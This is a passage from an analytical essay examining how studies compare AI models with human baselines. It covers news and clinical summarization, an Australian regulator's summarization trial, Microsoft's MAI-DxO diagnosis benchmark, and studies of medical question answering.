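Style may explain some of this. The model mostly combined passages copied from the article, in runs averaging about 12 words, while the freelancers' copied runs averaged about two. The rater who had also worked as a writer paraphrased heavily in their own summaries, yet preferred the model's summaries 57 percent of the time.

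Zhang and colleagues conclude that Instruct Davinci was on par with the freelancers. This is a reasonable reading of the averages, but it applies to copywriters who spent about 15 minutes on each article. The study did not test whether the model could match an experienced news editor.

### Doctors' summaries of clinical records

Medical datasets seem to offer a better baseline, because doctors wrote many of the human summaries in them while treating patients. Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023), in *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization*, used six such datasets to compare eight models. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2024, and Peters and Chin-Yee contrast its result with their own.

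The researchers first adapted the models to the task, training some further on the datasets and adding examples to the prompt for GPT-4, which did best. For each new document, they found the most similar documents in the dataset and gave them to GPT-4 with their human summaries, telling it to use these examples as a guide to wording. GPT-4 therefore had more guidance on style than it would have if someone pasted a document into a chatbot.

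Physicians then compared GPT-4's summaries with the human ones on three tasks:

- to condense the findings of a radiology report into an "impression", the brief conclusion meant for the doctor who ordered the scan
- to reduce a patient's message to one question of at most 15 words
- to turn a progress note from intensive care into a short list of the patient's medical problems

Five radiologists judged the radiology reports, and five hospital physicians judged the other two tasks. Each saw 100 pairs per task, in random order and without labels, and said which summary was more complete, which contained less false information and which contained less unimportant information. In the pooled answers, the two summaries were equivalent in 45 percent of cases, GPT-4's was better in 36 percent, and the human one was better in 19 percent. This is usually reported as the model being at least as good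 81 percent of the time, but the human experts were also at least as good 64 percent of the time.

GPT-4's summaries were significantly more complete than the human ones on all three tasks, although they were about as long. They were also more correct and more concise overall, except that the radiologists did not find the model's impressions more concise. Van Veen and colleagues suggest this was because the prompt asked for "minimal text" without giving a word limit.

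GPT-4 also fabricated information less often than the human experts. It misread something ambiguous in 6 percent of samples, got a stated fact wrong in 2 percent and invented information in 5 percent, compared with 9, 4 and 12 percent for the human summaries. Some of the human errors were plain mistakes, such as writing "left" for "right". In one case, a rater blamed the model for an invented urinary tract infection that was in the human expert's list, not the model's.

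However, the study counted information as invented if nobody could infer it from the input text, a single progress note. A doctor on the ward may also have seen the patient, the laboratory results or yesterday's chart, so some of the "inventions" in the doctors' lists could have been true. This matters because inventions make up 7 of the 12 percentage points that separate the human experts from GPT-4 when the three error rates are added together.

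Radiology impressions raise the same problem. Radiologists sometimes recommended another scan or noted that nothing had changed since the previous one. GPT-4 had no access to earlier scans, so the researchers told the raters to ignore such phrases. That made the comparison fairer to the model, but it also denied the radiologists credit for information the ordering doctor may want.

The researchers also asked what could happen to a patient if a doctor relied on the worse summary of a pair. They selected 27 radiology pairs and 44 progress-note pairs in which raters had seen a difference in completeness or correctness. Across all samples, with the remaining pairs counted as harmless, they put the likelihood of possible harm at 14 percent for the human summaries and 12 percent for GPT-4's, and the extent of harm at 22 and 16 percent. These figures rest on judgments about hypothetical patients,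 and a gap of two points is small for 71 pairs. Still, they give some reason to think GPT-4's advantage went beyond trivial details.

The human writers worked under different conditions. Doctors wrote the radiology impressions and problem lists during routine care, for colleagues who would act on them. Three medical experts wrote the short patient questions for the dataset, so that a search could find complete answers, and a doctor checked them. The study did not control how long any of these people spent. Van Veen and colleagues cite research in which physicians spent up to two hours on documentation for each hour with patients, so some of the notes may well have been hurried. A mistake such as confusing left and right at the end of a shift doesn't mean the radiologist lacks knowledge, but it still makes the patient's report wrong.

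Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, dispute the claim that models outperform medical experts. They reviewed 30 studies and found that half used data from intensive care and more than half used radiology reports. They suspect that researchers chose these tasks because the data were available, and they doubt that radiologists need a machine to write impressions. Few of the studies tested combining many documents from several weeks, which ward doctors often have to do. The harm analysis was unusual, since none of the other 29 studies in the review had examined risks to patients.

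### Staff summaries at an Australian regulator

A 2024 trial at the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, gave the opposite result. ASIC hired Amazon Web Services to test whether a model could summarize public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. The trial ran from mid-January to mid-February. The team compared several models and chose Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta.

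The task was narrower than general summarization. According to the Crikey report quoted in Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*, the summaries had to focus on mentions of ASIC, recommendations and references to more regulation, with context and page numbers. Ten ASIC employees of varying seniority received the same task. Assessors scored the summaries for coherence, length, references to ASIC, references to regulation, and how well they identified recommendations.

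Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024) reports that the staff summaries received 61 of 75 points (81 percent) and the model's received 35 (47 percent). The staff scored higher on every criterion and every submission. Their lead was largest in finding references to ASIC in long documents, which the trial report calls a notoriously hard task for this type of model. ASIC employees also had an obvious advantage at this task.

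The number of documents is less certain than the scores. Crikey reports five, but FST Media's *ASIC's GenAI experiment fails to pass muster* quotes Graham Jefferson, ASIC's digital and transformation lead, telling a Senate committee that there were around 50. Five is probably the right number for the final assessment, because Crikey was writing about the published report. That is a small sample, although a gap of 34 percentage points is hard to attribute to one unusual submission.

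The five assessors read the original submissions and then scored summaries labeled A and B, according to Landymore, in *Government Test Finds That AI Wildly Underperforms Compared to Human Employees*. Nobody had told them that a model was involved, but three said afterward that they had suspected it. Their suspicion could have lowered the model's scores, but their complaints were specific. In comments collected by interest.co.nz's *The Australian Securities and Investment Commission assessed if GenAI is good*, one assessor objected that the model had wrongly presented legal professional privilege as a conflict of interest. Another wrote that it had listed recommendations from an attachment as if they were the submission's own.

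The trial report gives the main reasons not to read much into the result. The trial tested one model at one point in time, on one kind of inquiry, and better models came out while it was still running. The team spent only a week improving the model's settings and prompts, even though specific prompts had clearly produced better summaries than generic ones. Llama 2 also failed to supply page numbers, a fault the report describes as fixable. Crikey's headline, that AI is worse than humans "in every way" at summarizing, is therefore much too broad.

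ASIC said it had tried AI because reading all the submissions was becoming too onerous, RNZ (2024) reports. If an inquiry attracts hundreds of submissions, the realistic alternative to a model's summary of some of them may be no summary at all. The rubric gave no credit for speed, so the scores did not reflect this benefit. However, the assessors thought Llama 2's summaries might create more work, because someone would have to check them and the originals sometimes presented the information better. If so, the summaries would not have been worth having even for submissions that no employee had time to summarize.

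### Which question each kind of human text answers

Existing text, such as the Daily Mail's highlights, is a useful baseline for a publisher who wants a model to write the same kind of text. It is a weak baseline for broader questions about human ability, because its writers may have had a different task from the model's. The BBC sentences are an extreme case, because the model sees only the article with the sentence removed, while the writers did not have to work from that remaining text.

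Researchers who commission summaries can give people and models the same source, length and intended reader. Zhang and colleagues matched the source and the length, but told only the freelancers to write for a newsletter's readers. They answered the fairly clear question of whether the model's summary is as good as one from a freelancer hired for $4, which someone who runs a small newsletter might want to know. But commissioned work lacks some of the pressures and supports of a real job; the freelancers, for example, had no subscribers to lose and no editor to correct them.

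Text that staff write on the job is the baseline for deciding whether to replace them, and it includes the shortcuts they take when they are busy. If the model does better, the reason may be that the staff are overworked, which a hospital could also address by hiring another doctor. The staff's text may also contain knowledge that the model was never given.

Some studies mix these baselines. Van Veen and colleagues' pooled percentages combine impressions and problem lists from routine care with patient questions that experts wrote for a dataset. The ASIC employees did a task from their normal work, but for an experiment whose results ASIC did not use in its regulatory work. Their 81 percent shows what staff can produce when asked to summarize a particular document. It may overstate the quality of the summaries they would write with a hundred more submissions waiting.

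### Clinical comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later studies have examined longer documents, especially the discharge summaries that hospitals send to a patient's next doctor. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* (2026) notes that the results of these studies are mixed and warns against applying Van Veen and colleagues' finding to such documents.

In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (2025), physicians revised summaries of 100 hospital stays until they met a quality standard. They changed 31.5 percent of the model's text on average and 44.8 percent of the physician-written text. According to the study, doctors write such summaries while dealing with more patients, more complicated cases and repeated handovers between shifts, and they copy passages forward from earlier notes without editing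 them. The model therefore did better than busy doctors, which is the relevant comparison for a hospital where doctors will remain busy. The percentage of text changed is a rough measure, though, since deleting a harmless repetition can count for more than correcting a dose.

In April 2025, a Dutch academic hospital compared 292 pairs of discharge summaries, each with one written by a physician and one by a model built into the hospital's records system. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians who did not know the source of each summary gave both versions a median total of 14 out of 15. The physicians' summaries were more complete and the model's were more concise, but correctness did not differ significantly.

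Although the totals were equal, both reviewers trusted the physician's summary in 95.5 percent of cases and the model's in only 85.3 percent. They rejected nine of the model's summaries outright, about 3 percent. A hospital that sends out thousands of summaries a year would care more about those rejections than about the medians, especially since scores so close to the maximum make it hard to tell good summaries from excellent ones.

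People did better in *Human medical documentation significantly outperforms ChatGPT‐4o in critical clinical dimensions* (2026), a study of 20 children's orthopedic cases. Three evaluators gave the human-written medical histories an average of 5.2 and ChatGPT-4o's 4.5. The largest gaps were in describing the accident and keeping places and times consistent, details a surgeon needs to get right. With so few cases from one specialty, the study is weak evidence about medical records in general.

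Summaries commissioned from specialists are a more demanding test. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), headache specialists scored summaries by other specialists and by several models. The best model, Claude Sonnet, scored nearly the same as the specialists for correctness (9.12 against 9.14) and the same for conciseness. The specialists scored higher for completeness (8.86 against 8.40) and usefulness (8.14 against 7.34), but neither difference was statistically significant.

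This does not prove that Claude Sonnet and the specialists were equally good. The gap in usefulness narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057), and a larger study might well have confirmed it. Evaluators also ranked the expert's summary first in 26 of 50 cases, even though it was competing with several models. A similar caution applies to *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* (2026), which covers summaries of a consensus statement about knee rehabilitation.

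The newer work supports Van Veen and colleagues' finding that a model can match or beat clinicians on some summaries, but not a general claim that models outperform medical experts. Results depend heavily on the task and setup. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for reporting such studies, cites rates of invented information ranging from 1.47 to 61.6 percent. Several of these comparisons also use models that are no longer the best available, such as ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model that did worse in the comparison of orthopedic histories.

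For the same reason, the scores of Instruct Davinci and Llama 2 are now mainly of historical interest. The finding that the news references were poor does not depend on the model's age, because crowd workers rated the references directly. The ASIC result does depend on it, and the trial's report said that later models were expected to do better. An agency that wants a current answer would have to repeat the trial with a current model, and could make the test more realistic by using summaries its staff had written under their normal workload.

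## Diagnosing difficult cases: doctors with and without reference tools

Unlike a doctor summarizing a record, who has the whole record to work from, a doctor diagnosing a patient has to decide what to find out, and may look things up or call a colleague. In June 2025 Microsoft announced that its AI system had diagnosed difficult cases four times as accurately as experienced doctors. When the work appeared in *Science* in October 2026, news reports said the system was a little more than twice as accurate. Its score had barely changed, but the comparison now included doctors who could use reference tools.

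### How SDBench turns an article into a patient

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduces SDBench, a test built from 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The cases are teaching articles about real patients whose illness was hard to identify. The diagnoses range from Covid-19 pneumonia to low blood sugar in a newborn with a rare tumor.

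Earlier studies using this series gave the model the facts of the case all at once. In SDBench, the solver, a doctor or an AI model, starts with two or three sentences about the patient. One case begins with a 52-year-old man hospitalized in Argentina with a fever, low blood oxygen and cloudy patches on his lung images. The solver can then ask about the patient's history and examination, order tests, or give a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

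A language model called the Gatekeeper answers the requests. It has the full article, including the diagnosis, but is instructed to reveal only what a particular question or test would show. It refuses vague orders, so the solver has to ask for a complete blood count rather than "blood work". It also gives no hints and does not interpret results.

No article contains the result of every test a doctor might order. In early trials the Gatekeeper replied "not available" when a result was missing, so the solver could tell that the request was not leading toward the diagnosis. The researchers therefore had the Gatekeeper invent a result that fitted the rest of the case, without saying so. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as potentially problematic, and judged that none had given away the diagnosis.

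Another model, the Judge, compares the final diagnosis with the one in the article and scores it from 1 to 5:

- 5: the same diagnosis, or a more specific version of it
- 4: the right disease with a minor detail missing, so that treatment would be largely the same
- 3: the right general category, but with a major error, for instance about the cause or the part of the body
- 2: only a superficial resemblance
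- 1: completely wrong, and likely to lead to harmful care

A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct. The Judge ran on OpenAI's o3, the same model behind Microsoft's best results, so it might have been biased toward answers like its own. To check, physicians at Microsoft graded 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 of the doctors'. Their verdicts differed from the Judge's on five of the 112 diagnoses, and in four of those they considered the Judge's verdict too strict.

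SDBench also estimates what each diagnosis would cost, to discourage solvers from ordering every available test. It charges $300 for a visit, which covers any number of questions up to the next test order. A program matches each test to a billing code and looks up the code in a large American health system's 2023 price list.

### The DxO system

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO (DxO), is a set of instructions that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and another chooses tests that would distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth looks for cheaper tests, and a fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. Together they decide whether to ask a question, order tests or give a diagnosis.

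In one case, a patient in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. DxO asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis, for a total cost of $795.

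### Doctors without reference tools

For the human baseline, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians in the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They typed their questions and orders into a chat window connected to the same Gatekeeper. They were not allowed to use search engines, chatbots or other online medical information.

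| Solver | Correct | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, closed-book | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

All three versions of DxO in the table ran on o3 and were 4.0 to 4.3 times as accurate as the average physician. Fortune (2025) reported that DxO diagnosed cases "four times as accurately as physicians". The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* said DxO was four times better than experienced doctors "at diagnosing illnesses", but also asked whether this was right.

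Nori and colleagues barred search partly because the journal's cases are online, so a doctor could have found the answer by searching for the symptoms. They also wanted to measure what the doctors themselves could do, and some search engines show AI-generated summaries. These are good reasons to bar Google but weaker reasons to bar a medical textbook, which would help with a rare disease without containing the answer to this particular case.

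The restriction drew criticism as soon as the results came out. The trade magazine Medical Economics noted that the physicians had worked without textbooks, colleagues or AI tools. Online commenters objected that doctors often turn to reference works, especially for complex cases. Nori et al. acknowledge in their preprint that physicians normally have textbooks, colleagues and care guidelines.

Neither the doctors nor the models could search the web during the test, but this restriction put the doctors at a disadvantage. The models were trained on a vast amount of medical text and can draw on it without looking anything up. A family doctor who may never have seen a case of some rare disease doesn't memorize its details, because they are easy to find when needed. The closed-book score is useful for learning what doctors remember, but a patient choosing between a doctor and DxO would want to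 know how well the doctor does when able to look things up.

### Doctors with reference tools

The version published in *Science* on October 22, 2026, added the missing comparison and 325 cases of patients admitted through emergency departments. By then DxO was running on GPT-5.

| Cases and doctors | Doctors correct | DxO correct | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, closed-book | 22.3% | 83.2% | 3.7 | 60.9 |
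| Journal cases, open-book | 36.1% | 83.2% | 2.3 | 47.1 |
| Emergency admissions | 46.8% | 80.3% | 1.7 | 33.5 |

DxO's score differs by only three points between the two sets of cases, so nearly all of the change in the ratio comes from the doctors. Part of the change occurs because the ratio has a lower maximum when doctors do better. A perfect system would be 4.5 times as accurate as doctors who get 22.3 percent right, but only 2.1 times as accurate as doctors who get 46.8 percent right. That limit doesn't explain the whole change, because DxO's lead in percentage points is also smaller on the emergency cases, at 34 rather than 61.

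With textbooks and internet searches, doctors solved about 60 percent more of the journal cases than without them. The critics were therefore right that the closed-book rule had exaggerated the AI model's reported lead. But the tools closed less than a quarter of the gap between the doctors and the model, and doctors who had them still got nearly two in three cases wrong. Even the open-book score may overstate how well these doctors diagnose, because any who came across the published case would have had the answer.

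Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) used the open-book comparison when it reported that the tool was "more than twice as accurate as general physicians" on complex cases. Revell (2026) used the same comparison in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*. Both descriptions are fair because they name the kind of doctor and the kind of case. A Korean report, 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, was less careful. Its text gives all three ratios correctly, but a line under the headline says that the tool is 3.7 times as accurate as doctors for both rare diseases and emergencies, when the figure for emergencies was 1.7.

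The finding that AI outperformed doctors is easier to trust than any of the ratios. DxO beat the doctors in every comparison. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an emergency-room study by Brodeur and colleagues also favored AI over doctors, by 67 to 55 percent.

### How much of the lead belongs to DxO

Most of DxO's lead over the doctors comes from the language model it runs on. On the journal cases, GPT-5 with a short, simple prompt got 78.9 percent right, 2.2 times the open-book doctors' score, and DxO added about four percentage points to that.

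*Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on TechCrunch's reporting, gives results for other models. On the journal cases, DxO raised GPT-5.5's score from 72 to almost 87 percent and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 46.4 to almost 69 percent. GPT-5.5 was released in April 2026. DxO made little difference on the emergency cases, where GPT-5.5 scored about 85 percent with or without it.

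One hard case in the *Science* version shows what the panel can add. The patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and loose teeth. According to DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disorders and attributed the symptoms to a combination of causes. DxO connected the bleeding gums with the patient's earlier stomach surgery and low-fruit diet, and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

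With these results, the comparison with doctors also depends less on the choice of model. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash without DxO scored ten points higher than the open-book doctors on the journal cases. In the preprint, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, beat the most accurate of the 21 physicians.

### Generalists, specialists and teams

The doctors had no reference tools, and Сизов points out that neither specialists nor teams of doctors took part, though they usually handle cases this difficult.

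Nori and colleagues chose generalists because the cases cover too many fields for any one kind of specialist. They admit that a generalist might refer many of these patients. For example, a family doctor who suspects an unusual cancer is supposed to send the patient to an oncologist, who then arranges the tests needed to identify it. SDBench doesn't allow referrals, so a family doctor who can't name the exact cancer fails the case, even if sending the patient to the right colleague would have been excellent care.

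Specialists would be hard to include fairly. If the researchers gave a case to an oncologist, the oncologist could infer that it was probably cancer. One solution would be to let a generalist begin each case and choose a specialist to take over, as happens in a hospital, though the score would then measure their combined performance.

The preprint's top score of 85.5 percent creates another mismatch, because it comes from pooled answers but is compared with the average doctor working alone. The researchers ran several DxO panels on the same case and had another panel choose the final diagnosis. They could have tried pooling the doctors' answers too, since the 21 physicians had produced 764 diagnoses for 56 cases, or almost 14 per case.

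Pooling diagnoses greatly raised accuracy in the study by Barnett and colleagues, but the gain would probably be smaller here. When only one doctor in five is right, the correct diagnosis may not stand out among the wrong ones. The doctors also had different information because each had ordered different tests. Still, a pooled human score would be a better match for a pooled machine score.

The choice between the average and the best doctor matters about as much as the choice of tools. The most accurate physician in the preprint got 41 percent of cases right without references. DxO without a budget was twice as accurate as that physician and four times as accurate as the average one. Some of that 41 percent may be luck, since each physician completed only about 36 cases and this was the highest of 21 scores.

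### Twelve minutes per case

On average, the physicians spent 11.8 minutes on each case, asked 6.6 questions and ordered 7.2 tests. At that pace, 36 cases take about seven hours. There was no time limit, but the researchers had asked the physicians to complete as many cases as possible during the study.

Twelve minutes may be normal for a visit to a family doctor, but the patients in these articles had illnesses that often take days or weeks to identify. A doctor on a real ward can also think about a puzzling result overnight. The preprint doesn't show how much better the physicians would have done with an hour per case, because the researchers did not vary the time or the instruction to get through many cases.

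### Which cases the doctors and models saw

In the preprint, the physicians worked only on the 56 most recent cases, while the main results for the models cover all 304. This difference probably didn't inflate the models' lead, because they tended to do slightly better on the 56 than on the full set. A comparison on the same cases would have made their lead a little larger.

The researchers had set those 56 cases aside to check whether the models were remembering published answers. Most had appeared after the models' training data ended, and DxO did about as well on them as on the older ones. That is good evidence against memorization for the models in the preprint, but the check is less useful for newer models. GPT-5.5 came out after the journal had published all 304 cases, so its developers could have included any of them in its training data. Without DxO, it scored 72 percent, lower than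 GPT-5, so there is no sign that it had memorized the answers.

A more serious problem is that the journal cases include no healthy patients and none with harmless complaints. Nori and colleagues say they therefore could not measure false positives, where the system diagnoses a disease the patient doesn't have.

Suppose 1,000 people visit a doctor because they are tired, and 10 of them have a rare disease. A system correctly diagnoses 8 of the 10. If it wrongly diagnoses a rare disease in 5 percent of the other 990, about 50 people will get a frightening diagnosis and perhaps a biopsy they don't need. If it does so in 0.5 percent, only about 5 people will. A test that includes only the 10 people with a rare disease would score the system at 80 percent in either case.

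The Stack asked whether DxO could diagnose rare illnesses but fail to recognize common ones. SDBench can't show whether this is true, and its choice of cases may also lower the doctors' scores, because doctors learn to expect common illnesses before rare ones. A family doctor who assumes that a tired patient probably has nothing unusual will be right nearly every time in the clinic but wrong on most of the journal's cases.

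The 325 emergency cases are closer to ordinary medicine, which may be one reason the doctors did better on them. But they include only patients whom a hospital judged sick enough to admit. They leave out the patients whom emergency doctors examined and sent home, whom a system that overdiagnoses would harm most.

### When DxO is cheaper than a doctor

Fortune reported the figure of 85 percent alongside Microsoft's claim that DxO "gets to the correct diagnosis more cost-effectively than physicians". But the version that scored 85.5 percent cost 2.4 times as much per case as the physicians did, and the version that cost less than the physicians scored 79.9 percent.

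Microsoft's claim holds for the cost per correct diagnosis, which was about $8,400 for the most accurate version of DxO and about $14,900 for the physicians. However, this measure treats a case as finished after a wrong diagnosis. In reality, whether the physician or DxO was wrong, the patient would still be ill and would have more tests.

The same pattern appears in the *Science* version. DoNews reports that the open-book doctors spent an average of $4,725 per case, while DxO cost about 15 percent more, at $5,430. With a budget, DxO diagnosed 80.9 percent of cases correctly for $2,241 per case, less than half of what the doctors spent. GPT-5 alone cost $8,409. A hospital that wanted to save money would therefore not choose the version with the highest score.

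These figures are estimates of American prices for visits and tests. Nori and colleagues call them first-order approximations and note that they leave out the patient's discomfort, the risks of invasive tests and the time spent waiting for results. A scan with a low listed price can still be expensive for a patient who has to travel to another city to have it.

### What the researchers conclude

Nori and colleagues write that their results do not show that DxO works in real clinical decisions, and that they don't know whether its advantage extends to everyday illnesses. They call both the physicians' score and the costs first-order approximations. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also notes that the simulation did not show what would happen to patients.

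The preprint is bolder in a part titled "Explaining superhuman performance", where it argues that a language model combines a generalist's breadth with a specialist's depth. The same passage raises the question of whether the model should be compared with a single physician or a hospital's whole team. If the team is the proper comparison, the study has not shown superhuman performance, because no team took the test.

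Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* introduced the system in 2025, and its *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied the *Science* version. According to Сизов, the company defines medical superintelligence as the ability to outperform the strongest human-led health systems in reasoning and coordination at every stage of care. That goal makes the choice of baseline more important, because generalists working alone are far from the strongest health system.

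Microsoft plans to test DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in the emergency department and other settings. Patients will receive their usual care, and those who consent will also talk to DxO, so that researchers can compare its recommendations with the doctors'. The doctors will be able to use their normal tools and consult colleagues. Some patients will presumably have nothing seriously wrong, so the researchers could also count DxO's false alarms.

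## Everyday medical questions: volunteers, non-specialists, specialists and patients

Most people with medical questions ask about everyday problems rather than puzzling illnesses. They want to know, for example, whether they can wait until Monday to see a doctor about a headache, or whether two medicines are safe together. Without a chatbot, they might ask a stranger on the internet, a trainee doctor, a specialist or nobody. Researchers have used each of these alternatives as a baseline and have reached very different conclusions.

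### Volunteer doctors on Reddit

In 2023 Ayers and colleagues published the best-known early comparison in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They gave ChatGPT 195 questions that people had posted on Reddit and doctors had answered there. Health professionals compared the answers without knowing who had written them. They preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6 percent of 585 evaluations and rated its answers higher for both quality and empathy, as *Leveraging Generative AI and Large Language Models* reports.

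The doctors on Reddit were unpaid volunteers who would probably never hear from the patient again. Their answers were much shorter than ChatGPT's. A doctor who types "sounds like a muscle strain, see someone if it lasts two weeks" may have given sound advice, but it looks inadequate beside several paragraphs from ChatGPT. The doctors also couldn't do most of what they would do in a clinic, such as examining the patient and checking the medical record.

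ChatGPT's win is therefore relevant to someone about to post a question on Reddit, but it is much weaker evidence of how the chatbot compares with a doctor who has an appointment with the patient.

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* repeated the comparison with a large sample of online participants and got the same result. When the researchers coded the answers, they found that the chatbot's had more validation, more encouragement to follow up and more information, and seemed less hurried. But participants rated an answer as more empathetic if they believed a physician had written it, whoever actually wrote it. They gave the highest empathy ratings to chatbot answers they had been told were a physician's. The gap between doctors and chatbots would therefore be smaller if patients knew which was which, as they normally do.

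Newer models have also beaten this kind of baseline. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors used ten criteria, such as empathy and recognizing uncertainty, to rate answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Reddit replies tagged as coming from physicians. On nine of the criteria, at least 45 percent of ratings for the physicians' replies were negative. The models did better on every criterion except giving references. Beating a baseline this weak is little evidence of how good the models' answers were, but Gemini's answers also earned more than 90 percent agreement on nine criteria, which is a good score in absolute terms.

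*Human vs. artificial intelligence* got the opposite result with different doctors and different questions. Health professionals, mostly physicians, had sent in the questions, which were about complex drug treatments. The answers written by physicians were of much higher quality than ChatGPT's, and evaluators found factual errors three to eight times as often in the chatbot's answers. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT can handle lay questions but struggles at a professional level. That may be right, but the human baseline also changed, from doctors replying to strangers on Reddit to physicians advising colleagues on drug treatment.

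### Trainees and experts in 83 studies

*Artificial intelligence chatbot vs pathology faculty and residents*, a small study of a chatbot from January 2023, shows how much the level of training matters. ChatGPT and several groups of pathologists answered questions from a conference where doctors plan treatment for urological cancers and similar conditions. Senior faculty scored 4.75 and ChatGPT scored 4.10. Residents (doctors in specialist training) scored 3.50 if they had done research beforehand and 2.87 if they had not.

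The study was too small to show with confidence where ChatGPT fell between the faculty and the prepared residents. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT was comparable to the faculty because the difference between them was not statistically significant. But ChatGPT's difference from the prepared residents was not significant either, and the faculty did significantly better than those residents, so ChatGPT can't have been equal to both groups.

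*A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) pooled 83 studies of diagnosis published between June 2018 and June 2024. On average, the AI models were right 52.1 percent of the time. Physicians were more accurate, and the table shows by how much.

| Comparison group | Physicians' lead in percentage points | 95 percent confidence interval |
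|---|---|---|
| All physicians | 9.9 | −2.3 to 22.0 |
| Non-experts | 0.6 | −14.5 to 15.7 |
| Experts | 15.8 | 4.4 to 27.1 |

Only the gap between the models and the experts was statistically significant. For the non-experts, the interval runs from a lead of about 15 points for the models to a lead of about 16 points for the non-experts. Either group could have been much better, so the result does not show that they performed equally well.

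"Expert" also has a broad meaning here. Takita and colleagues counted trainees and residents as non-experts and everyone past that stage as experts, so a family doctor would count as an expert even on a rare eye disease. By this definition, the general practitioners whom DxO outscored were experts too.

Only 17 of the 83 studies tested physicians. Eleven of them tested experts and nine tested non-experts. Three tested both, so the experts and non-experts mostly worked on different cases. The analysis adjusted for medical specialty and several other features of the studies, but not for how hard the cases were. Six of the 17 studies were in radiology and one was in general medicine, so the results are a poor guide to everyday medical questions.

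Pooling old and new models is also a problem, because the pooled gap between models and experts depends on which model researchers studied most and doesn't describe either one. Suppose experts are right in 65 percent of cases, an old model in 45 percent and a new one in 75 percent. If nine studies test the old model and one tests the new one, the models average 48 percent and the experts lead by 17 points. If nine studies test the new model and one tests the old one, the models average 72 percent and lead the experts by 7 points.

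GPT-4 appeared in 54 of the 83 studies and GPT-3.5 in 40, but GPT-4o in only two. When Takita and colleagues compared each model with experts separately, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were significantly worse, while GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were not. The newer models may well have been better, but with so few studies of them, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that they matched experts. All of these models are now old, so the 52.1 percent is best treated as a historical figure.

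The average also mixes good and bad prompts. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* criticizes the analysis for not assessing how researchers had prompted the models, which most of the original studies had not reported in a standard way. When a study tried several prompts, Takita and colleagues averaged the results. This is reasonable for estimating what a typical user would get, but it understates what a model could do with the best prompt.

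### Emergency-room records and two physicians

Takita and colleagues warned that models might do worse when working from detailed hospital records, as one of the pooled studies had found. A later model, OpenAI's o1, did well with such records. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2026) tested it on real patients from the emergency room of Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston.

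The researchers picked 80 patients at random from a two-week period and could retrieve records for 79. The hospital had admitted all of them to a general medical ward or intensive care. For each patient, o1 and two physicians read the record as it stood at three points: when a nurse first assessed the patient (triage), after the emergency doctor's evaluation, and on admission. At each point they listed up to five possible diagnoses.

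Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them. When asked to guess whether a list came from a person or a model, both answered "can't tell" more than 80 percent of the time, so the blinding worked well. The table gives the preprint's figures for how often a list included the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Point in the visit | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
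|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Emergency doctor's evaluation | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The widely reported result of 67 versus 55 percent is for triage in the later version, and it is nearly the same as the preprint's comparison with the first physician.

The o1 model did better than both physicians every time, but the margins are small when counted in patients. It was right about nine more patients than the first physician at triage, and about three more at admission. The gap between the two physicians' numbers of correct answers was five patients at triage, eight after the emergency doctor's evaluation and six at admission. At the last two points, this gap was larger than the one between o1 and the better physician. A third physician might have done better than o1 or worse than both colleagues, and two physicians are too few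 to show which is more likely.

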